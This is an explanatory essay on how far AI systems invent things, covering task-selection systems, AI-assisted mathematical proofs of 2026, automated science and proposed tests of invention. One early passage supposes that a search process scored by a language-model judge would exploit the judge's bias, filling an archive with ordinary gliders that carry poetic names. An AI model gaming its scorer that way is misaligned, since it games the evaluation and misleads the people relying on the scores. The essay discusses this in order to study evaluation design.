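People can usually tell that a crumpled sheet is boring, so another option is to ask them, or to ask a language model that has read a great deal of what people find interesting. In 2023, Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune tried the second option in a system called OMNI. Its job was to choose which tasks an agent should practise next. Leaving out some details, the chance of choosing a task depends on

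learning progress × interestingness

Learning progress is how quickly the agent's success rate on a task is changing. Choosing tasks by learning progress alone can lead to a lot of pointless practice, because an agent that has learned to collect two pieces of wood can still make progress at collecting three, then four. OMNI gives a language model the tasks the agent already does well and uses it to pick out which of the others would be interestingly different. Boring tasks get a weight close to zero. In tests that included Crafter, a simple survival game, agents trained with OMNI learned more than agents that practised at random or followed learning progress alone.

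OMNI used a language model's judgements to choose practice tasks but measured success separately. Using the same judge to steer a process and to score the result would be much riskier. If the judge overrates gliders with poetic names like "The Silent Heron", a program that searches for high scores will probably exploit this and fill the archive with ordinary gliders that have such names. A language model may also share the biases of the model that produced the work, so both might rate a clichéd metaphor, such as time as a river, as good.

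A panel of people who had no part in steering the process would be a better check, but slower and more expensive. Panelists also get tired and forget what they saw last month. An organiser could test them by slipping in crumpled sheets and lightly altered copies of old designs. If the panel rated those as new and interesting, its other ratings would be hard to trust.

### Endless for how long, and to whom?

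All of these scores come from finite runs. The original POET and Enhanced POET had similar counts early in the comparison above. Enhanced POET takes about four days to run 20,000 iterations, so after two days there would have been little reason to prefer either system. DeepMind's AdA, described in the previous section, took about a month to level off, and Enhanced POET's designers expect their system to level off eventually too.

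Even a proof that a process never stops might not be worth much. Suppose system A makes 100 discoveries on its first day, 50 on its second, 33 on its third and so on, dividing 100 by the number of the day. Its total has no upper limit. System B makes 90 discoveries on its first day and 1% fewer each day after that, so its total can never exceed 9,000. Yet B would pass 1,000 discoveries within a fortnight, while A would need about 34 years to reach 1,000 and far longer than the age of the universe to reach 9,000.

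Labelling a system "open-ended" or "not open-ended" leaves out most of what a user would want to know. It seems much more useful to report how quickly new results become rarer and whether more computing brings them back.

The definition by Hughes and colleagues implies that the observer matters as much as the length of the run. A judge who sees only the latest 20 designs can't tell that number 900 repeats number 12. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore say who judged the results and how much of the history they could see.

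### A fair comparison with people

Individual people run out of ideas too. Someone who had to design a new paper aeroplane every day would probably start repeating himself within a few months. Human open-endedness comes mostly from communities, whose members copy, dispute and improve one another's ideas, so comparing an AI system with one person would be too easy a test.

A fairer test might give fifty hobbyists and an AI system the same starting designs and tools. Limiting both sides to the same number of designs would remove the AI's advantage in speed, but giving them equal budgets might let the AI submit a million designs against the hobbyists' thousand and win on volume. As a compromise, both sides could have the same budget, but each could submit only its best 20 designs a month to a panel that doesn't know who made them. The AI side should be free to mix different models, since fifty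 people have different tastes. If both sides did well in January but only the hobbyists were still surprising the panel in December, that would be good evidence of a gap in open-endedness.

The panel would also need to know whether ideas were building on each other. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* separates cumulative novelty from novelty that is not cumulative or that comes from recombination. An organiser could test for cumulative novelty by running a second copy of the AI system without its best designs from the first month. If the copy's later designs were just as good as the original's, the original's later designs probably didn't depend on those early ones.

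No 2026 test goes this far. The rebuilt Picbreeder probably comes closest, because its agents had no assigned target and its designers compared them with both people and chance.

### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize has announced little about its next benchmark beyond its aim and target date. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that work on a fourth version had already started in March, and that ARC Prize planned to release new versions annually over the next two years if AI progress warranted it. The focus is still invention, as Mike Knoop said in September, and Faisal reports that ARC Prize aims to launch in the first quarter of 2027. ARC Prize thinks the leading systems can now work exhaustively through open problems once people have formalised them, which would explain why it wants to test something else.

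None of these accounts describes a sample task, a scoring rule or a human baseline. ARC Prize also wrote in September that it was exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, but it did not promise to include this in ARC-AGI-4.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger, who are outsiders, sketch how they might extend AlexNot, their puzzle-solving program without neural networks, to a test of "open-ended innovation". Their sketch is a guess at how a program might attempt the test, not evidence of what the test will contain.

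If ARC-AGI-4 keeps the form of the earlier versions, with private tasks and a top score of 100%, it will have a finish line. It could then measure whether a system can come up with a new idea when a task requires one, but it would be a poor test of whether the system keeps producing new ideas. Testing that would require long runs, which are expensive. According to TBPN Digest, ARC Prize set a limit of $10,000 per verification run when it launched ARC-AGI-3. Astra's later runs on ARC-AGI-3's short games cost about $17,000 to $50,000.

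## How much have AI systems already invented, and with how much human help?

An invention takes at least five steps: choosing a problem, supplying the central idea, working out the details, checking the result and judging that it matters. The inventor of the wheeled suitcase, for example, had to spot the problem, think of wheels, find a way to attach them that would survive a kerb, test the suitcase in a station and decide that people would want one.

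When one person does all five, nobody needs to separate them. David Holmes, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, a statement about AI signed by thousands of mathematicians, makes a similar point about authorship in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. He says the traditional concept "bundled together a lot of things", such as having the idea, writing the text and answering questions about it afterwards. AI systems now do some of these jobs and leave others to people, so the question of whether an AI invented something often has no yes-or-no answer.

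Inventions also differ in how far they depart from what came before. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three types of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, such as wheels and luggage. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing set of rules, as a chess player does with a new opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think things they couldn't before. For example, geometers assumed for two thousand years that exactly one line through a given point runs parallel to a given line, until some of them dropped the assumption in the 19th century and got new geometries.

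Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that are new in history. The mathematical results of 2026 are new in history, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding tricks were probably new only to the system.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. If it is true, mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below any given number with very small errors. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude.

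Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge was already trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler "toy" setting, and he found the right place to try them on the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a version of the problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at each solution *m* times over. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so

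number of solutions × *m* ≤ *D*

If a polynomial has degree 1,000 and each solution is a zero repeated 20 times, there can be at most 50 solutions. Differentiating reveals a repeated zero because the derivative is zero there too, as with x² and its derivative, 2x, at x = 0. The method is hard to copy for whole numbers, which have no derivatives. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in long chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that for a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain should have √X links, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

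The central idea seems to have come from both Alpöge and Claude, with Alpöge contributing more at the start and Claude more at the end. This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses the months of expert guidance and concludes that current AI could not have done it alone. The guidance clearly helped, but it is harder to know whether it was indispensable, since nobody seems to have published a comparable attempt without it.

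Software did almost all of the checking. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes four checks: that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves this statement and not a subtly different one, and that the steps are valid. Several independently written proof checkers accepted the proof.

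Even here an AI helped, since Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used Claude Code to run checks on all 175,187 files of the proof. Claude only started the programs, and fixed software that anyone can run again produced the results, so the process is less circular than it sounds.

### Three more cases

A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of villages. For decades, computer scientists wanted a method of finding one that uses no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method in November. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that its main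 ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify.

This is probably the best evidence that an AI has supplied a central idea, because the three academics involved had a career incentive to claim more credit for it than they did.

A team of AI agents at Google DeepMind worked on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. In some number systems, a number can break down into primes in more than one way, and an object called the class group measures the extent of this. The conjecture, which Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in the 1980s, predicts how often each class group occurs. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the agents proved one case and that a computer checked the main theorems. "Guidance" could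 mean anything from choosing the target to supplying the strategy, so this case is weaker evidence about where the ideas came from.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of its keys. If that strength were 128 bits, for example, an attacker would need 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme a day after publication.

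| Case | Chose the problem | Central idea | Worked it out | Checked it | Judged that it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Mathematicians | Alpöge and Claude | Mostly Claude | Proof-checking software | Mathematicians, long before |
| Minimum spanning trees | Computer scientists | GPT-6.2 Astra | Mostly Astra; the authors simplified it | The authors | Computer scientists, long before |
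| Cohen–Lenstra case | Number theorists | The agents and Pagano, in unclear shares | The agents | A computer, for the main theorems | Number theorists, long before |
| HAWK attack | People evaluating new standards | Claude and one researcher | Mostly Claude | Anthropic, and presumably HAWK's designers | HAWK's designers, by withdrawing it |

People filled the first column every time. Except for HAWK, they had also filled the last one before the AI started.

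### How typical is the human guidance?

The Riemann proof took more human steering than most of the year's results. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a count of 377, most of them from a single prompt, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, gives 706. By either count, such results don't generally require months of work with an expert, though a problem as hard as the Riemann Hypothesis may have.

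A result from a single prompt can still depend on a great deal of human thought, as with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. The problem includes the question of whether a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a point where its speed becomes infinite, known as blowup. Scientific American reported that the AI used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were applying the same approach to the closely related Euler equations at the same time, with significant help from AI.

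Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explained the strategy, which is to start with a known flow and keep adding small, localised ripples. The slower parts of the flow amplify each ripple until it dominates, just as the next, finer one is added. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already made this work with a somewhat rough outside force, and the new results use a smooth one. That is a major advance, but the strategy already existed, so in Boden's terms the advance looks like exploration.

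In July, Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. If a certain measure of a formula's local stretching is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another formula of the same kind should always undo it. In one dimension this is easy. The formula 2x + 3 stretches everything by 2, and (x − 3) ÷ 2 undoes it. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in higher dimensions.

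A counterexample like this one can be checked with a calculation, whereas a proof can take months to check. A mathematician can calculate the stretching and then, say, find two different inputs that give the same output. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that the result had already been verified when the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. The human help was light, since Claude worked while Alpöge watched the World Cup final. But the problem came from a colleague, Akhil Mathew, whom Alpöge thanked for suggesting it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

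### Did any of these results contain a new concept?

In March, Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that seemed unrelated. By that reasoning, the proof should contain a new idea.

It isn't clear yet that it does. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, wrote on the day of the release that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a wide network of links between number theory and other fields. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio similarly said the proof drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. This would mean the proof combines an enormous amount of existing mathematics.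 Such combinations can still be profound, and a connection nobody had made before is one of the two things Tao was hoping for.

Alpöge thinks there are new ideas in it, and calls one from the toy setting "new and shocking". Other specialists haven't been able to confirm this. One told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's summary "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. A written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Marcus complains that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it about how to do mathematics, which is true, but two days after the release was too soon to expect any.

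In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) thinks this might be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and experts first took it for a mistake but later admired it. The move was brilliant, but it was exploration within the rules of Go, so the comparison doesn't imply that anything transformational has happened.

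A clearer case of a new method comes from an amateur who solved a 60-year-old problem by asking an AI. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the AI seems to have used a method that was new to problems of that kind and may be useful elsewhere. Tao's explanation was that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". An AI that doesn't share a field's habits can evidently find things the field has missed, even ones that are not very deep.

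The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it harder to argue, as some people have, that language models can't produce new concepts. Before the proof, an article in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity reported the view that the hardest problems require ideas so foreign that they need a new mathematical language, which language models are "inherently incapable of creating". Either the Riemann hypothesis was not among the hardest problems, or it didn't need such ideas, or Alpöge supplied all of them, or Claude supplied some. The second seems to me quite a plausible reading of Tao's first impression, but it would mean that mathematicians had misjudged what hard problems require.

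An AI can use human mathematics and still have invented something, just as mathematicians get credit for results that build on other people's work. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, said that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but that no human should get credit for the solution.

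None of these results has yet started a research programme. A concept proves its worth when other people use it for problems it wasn't made for, which usually takes years. Tao (2026) worried in early September that AI could make this less likely. He wrote that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes might arrive in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Mathematicians who struggle with a problem often build tools that turn out to be more valuable than the answer, and fewer will do so if the answer arrives first.

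In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as people say it has solved chess and Go. The analogy is imperfect because mathematicians keep deciding what to ask next, while chess has one fixed goal.

### Papers and experiments outside mathematics

Sakana AI's AI Scientist, from 2024, was an early attempt to automate every step of research. People gave it a topic in machine learning and some working code. A language model proposed ideas, searched the literature to see if they were new, changed the code, ran the experiments and wrote a paper, which another model reviewed. Each paper cost about $15 or less.

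The papers looked better than they were. When Joeran Beel and colleagues evaluated the system in 2025, 5 of the 12 experiments it proposed failed because of coding errors. It also classified established ideas as new, including micro-batching, a standard way of splitting up training data. Any claim to invention depends on judging novelty, which was among the system's weakest abilities.

A second version no longer needed the starting code. In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers written by this version to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Human reviewers gave one an average score of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The paper reported that a proposed training method had not helped. This shows that an AI can write a competent minor paper, but staff had picked the three submissions from a larger number, and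 Sakana judged that none was good enough for the main conference. These systems ran on models that are now very old, so their failures are weak evidence of what a similar system could do with Astra or Fable 5.2.

In laboratory science, the most striking confirmed results come from AI systems that people gave a narrow goal. Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues (2025) used AI models trained on DNA to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The designs were new, but the team chose a well-studied virus as the template and decided which bacteria the new viruses should infect.

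Robin, a system built by the non-profit research group FutureHouse, did more of the thinking. In 2025 people asked it for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed a biological process to boost and a list of drugs that might boost it. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the results and suggested the next round. This work led to ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma, which boosted the process in cells in a dish. The result confirmed the AI's hypothesis experimentally, but it is far from showing that the drug helps patients.

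Robots can also do the experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had tested over 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells and cut the cost of making them by 40%. People chose the measure to improve, as they do when AlphaEvolve works on programs.

The A-Lab in Berkeley shows that automatic checks can overstate what an AI system has invented. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Its software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from X-ray patterns. Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. The robots had worked as intended, but the software's identification of the products was unreliable. Many of the products were probably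 known compounds whose atoms were arranged less neatly than the software assumed.

### Why progress is fastest where a computer can check

AI has two advantages in verifiable domains, which are fields such as mathematics or programming where a computer can check whether an answer is right. During training, developers can reward correct answers millions of times without paying anyone to grade them. After training, a system can try huge numbers of ideas and discard the ones that fail.

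Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 0.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 600 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Even if nearly all of a system's attempts are wrong, it can therefore be nearly certain to find an answer, provided that something reliable picks it out. If the proof checker were replaced by a judge who recognises every good idea but also approves 5% of the bad ones, the judge would approve the 3 or so correct attempts out of 600 along with about 30 wrong ones. About ten in eleven approved ideas would be wrong, and in biology, acting on each of those might waste a month.

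Scientific American reported that Claude improved a partial result about the Riemann hypothesis in August, after 650 ideas that didn't work. Sixty subordinate copies of Claude vetted the approaches. A laboratory studying eye disease could not afford to test that many bad ideas.

Verification doesn't cover all five steps, even in mathematics. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving or that a written explanation matches the code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement did not correspond to the written one. An automatic check greatly reduces the effort of working out and checking, and it helps with central ideas because a system can test many of them, but it doesn't help with the first or last step.

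The big open question is how far skill in verifiable domains carries over to others. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test", including AI research (quoted by Mowshowitz). These views are compatible, because the quality of a wedding plan is very hard to test definitively.

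Some experimental evidence on transfer comes from smaller and older models. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models trained for mathematics and found that most failed to carry their gains over to other kinds of task. Models that learned from their own successful attempts transferred much more than models that had copied worked solutions, which fits the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues that the first method also causes less forgetting.

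Another study bears on whether people, and perhaps AI, can judge an AI's ideas before anyone tests them. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas about language models, some from experts and some from an AI, with each researcher spending over 100 hours on one idea. In an earlier experiment, reviewers had rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts'. After the researchers had done the work, scores for the AI's ideas fell much more than scores for the experts' ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared. Plausible ideas are easy to produce, and they can go on seeming plausible for a long time when there is no quick way to check them.

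### What AI has done without being asked

AI systems can now work out a long argument from a given goal. Claude ran for 11 days, largely on its own, to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which people had already proved. According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the goal. AI is also becoming very good at checking other people's work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page attempt at the Riemann hypothesis by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo appeared online, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

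The minimum spanning tree result makes it hard to deny that an AI can also supply a central idea. The remaining human contribution is mostly deciding what to prove, as Fermat did in one line.

Claude's August result comes closest to filling the gap. Someone had asked it to tackle the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but in the attempt it raised the lower limit on the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that lie where Riemann conjectured they all do, to 67.2%. Anthropic calls the result an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude noticed that the result was worth reporting, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

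Claude fell short of its original goal and reported partial progress instead. That involved some judgement about what matters, and arguably some choice of problem. But mathematicians had been pushing up the same number for decades, so Claude didn't have to work out for itself that a higher one would interest them.

In none of these cases did an AI raise a question that nobody had asked, answer it and turn out to be right that it was important. This may be partly because of what people ask AIs to do. A company that wants to impress the public will aim its models at famous problems, because everyone already agrees that those matter. If an AI posed an excellent new question in October, among several hundred other results, people might not have noticed it yet.

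## How could a test show that an AI invented something?

A convincing test has to rule out that somebody else had the idea first. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved 10 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, and it had listed these 10 as open only because he didn't know of any solutions. He replied that GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published.

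A model may also have read an answer in training and reproduce it without citing anything. Many results recombine existing ideas in ways that fall somewhere between copying and inventing, and experts can take a long time to decide how original such a result is. It can take even longer to find out whether a new idea is valuable. Bernhard Riemann described curved spaces with any number of dimensions in 1854, and physicists had little use for them until Einstein needed them about sixty years later. A test with quick results therefore needs an examiner who already knows what matters. But such an examiner will usually set the problem too, so the test will measure problem-solving more than invention.

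### The Lovelace Test

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci named a test after her in 2001. They thought that Alan Turing's famous test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation, encouraged programmers to build tricks. A programmer can fool the judges while knowing exactly how the trick works, so the three of them made the programmer the judge. A system passes the Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions:

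1. It produces something, such as a story.
2. It does so through a process it can repeat, so a one-off hardware fault doesn't count.
3. Its designers, or people with the same knowledge and resources, can't explain how it did so.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci wrote BRUTUS, a storytelling program whose output could look creative. It fails the test because they could explain how it produced the stories.

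Some critics find the third condition too strict. The computer scientist Mark Riedl, who proposed a replacement test in 2014, noted the objection that no system could ever pass because anyone with the resources to build it could eventually explain its output.

The condition is also vague about what counts as an explanation. OpenAI's engineers could in principle list every multiplication behind one of Astra's sentences, and if such a list is an explanation, no program can pass. If they also have to say why the model produced that idea instead of another, nearly everything a language model writes passes. The result would then depend on how well researchers understand the insides of neural networks, and the same model could pass at first but fail later because its designers had learned more about it.

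In Riedl's version, a person asks for a story, picture or other artefact that meets certain constraints, and adds constraints until the system fails. A referee rejects requests that an ordinary person couldn't meet. This gives a usable score, but the person now decides what the system creates.

### General relativity from the library of 1911

In Demis Hassabis's test, a system trained only on the knowledge of 1911 has to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in November 1915. The worth of this theory is already well established.

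Most of the ingredients of general relativity were available in 1911. In 1905 Einstein had published special relativity, which covers motion but not gravity. In 1907 he had realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, and in 1911 he used this idea to predict that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Riemann's geometry of curved spaces was over fifty years old. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit rotates by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. The missing ingredients were the idea that gravity is a curvature of space and time, and the equations relating this curvature to matter.

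Examiners could check a proposed theory with numbers. In general relativity, each lap of an orbit adds an extra rotation of

6πGM ÷ (c² × a × (1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury the formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds a century. But that figure was already in the library, so a system could adjust a wrong theory until it produced 43. The bending of starlight by the Sun is a better check, because nobody measured it until 1919. The full theory predicts 1.75 arcseconds, while a system that had merely absorbed Einstein's 1911 paper would answer 0.83, about half as much.

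The prompt could give away much of the answer. An examiner might choose any of these:

- "What should physicists work on next?"
- "Find a theory of gravity that is consistent with special relativity."
- "Describe gravity as the curvature of space and time."

With the first prompt, the system has to choose the problem. With the second, it is given the problem, though Einstein's own papers had already posed it by 1911. With the third, it is given the central idea and has to work out the mathematics. That would be a large hint, since David Hilbert reached essentially the same equations in late 1915 after hearing Einstein lecture on the approach. People can also help afterwards. If a system proposed a thousand theories and a modern physicist picked the right one, the physicist would have supplied the judgement.

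Later text is hard to keep out of the training data. Libraries misdate books, and a scan of an 1890 textbook may include an introduction from 1960. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that they released in 2026, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They filtered out later material, but the model could still give some details of the Second World War. Developers can also introduce later information when they train such a model to hold a conversation, if they use a modern model to write the examples or grade the answers.

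There is also very little old text. In December 2025 a team that included economic historians at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models for studying how people in the past thought, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. Each has 4 billion weights and was trained on 80 billion tokens. Llama 3 was trained on almost 190 times as much text. Much of the old text is also full of scanning errors. The Talkie team found that a model learned only about 30% as efficiently from pages read by ordinary scanning software as from pages that people had transcribed.

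Neither project is a proper attempt at Hassabis's test. Talkie's training data runs to 1930, so it could include text about general relativity, and even the earliest Ranke-4B model's data ends two years too late. Michael Hla tried something closer in 2026, with a small model trained on text from before 1900. Given observations from famous experiments, the model could generate the statement that light comes in definite quantities of energy, a founding idea of quantum theory. Its output even suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, a founding idea of general relativity. But stating these ideas falls far short of developing the theories, and Hla considered the model too small for meaningful reasoning. The prompts also helped, because choosing which experiments to show the model requires knowing which ones mattered.

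A failure would show very little at this scale. To interpret it, developers could train a second model of the same size on the same amount of modern text, including explanations of general relativity. If the second model couldn't calculate Mercury's orbit even after reading about the theory, the older model's failure would show only that both were too small. If the second model could use the theory easily and the older model still never came close to it after thousands of attempts, the failure would be some evidence that the older model lacked the ability to invent such a theory.

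### Problems nobody has solved

Open problems remove the need for old text, because nobody has written a solution for a model to memorise. But most reports of AI solving them leave out how often it failed. For its October release, OpenAI did say how many problems it had posed. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers form 372 groups of results, from about 4,000 problems. That is a success rate of about 9%, or 6% counting only the results that OpenAI described as full solutions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. For the others, outsiders can't tell whether a person put part of the central idea into the prompt.

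Epoch AI ran a more controlled test in September. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the Erdős problems that were still open in August. He chose the ones he found most difficult and interesting, and included only those for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

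Each model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so that software could check the result. It got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access or human guidance. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

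Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and its total rose to five. The table covers all attempts.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

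Problem 1 concerns sets of numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra disproved this.

Together, these attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. There were 172 failed attempts at 56 of the unsolved problems. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, as did the four proofs of problem 126. This would be evidence against memorisation, because a model reciting from its training data would more likely have given the same argument each time.

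The 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before writing it in Lean. An OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Progress has been quick since September. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release.

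Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. The distinction is less sharp inside a long proof, though. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover what the crucial intermediate results should be than to prove them. A model that proves a hard theorem has presumably had to pose some good smaller questions, but always for the purpose of proving that theorem.

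### Research taste with a clear score

Outside mathematics, a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test described each experiment to a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, which ran it and reported the results. The tested model never wrote experiment code, and human experts worked through the same assistant, so differences in programming skill mattered little.

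Each attempt could use 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The main measure was

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ hours the model needed to reach it

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The average cost of a run was $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

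Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. By contrast, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of the problems without telling the models the scoring method. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four problems the drop could be due to chance.

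They then looked for inventions directly. Another model searched the literature and sorted 540 of the models' submissions into four classes: those that tuned a known recipe, combined known parts, modified a part, or contained a part that was not in the literature. Only the last class counted as "Invented", and none of the 540 submissions belonged in it, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

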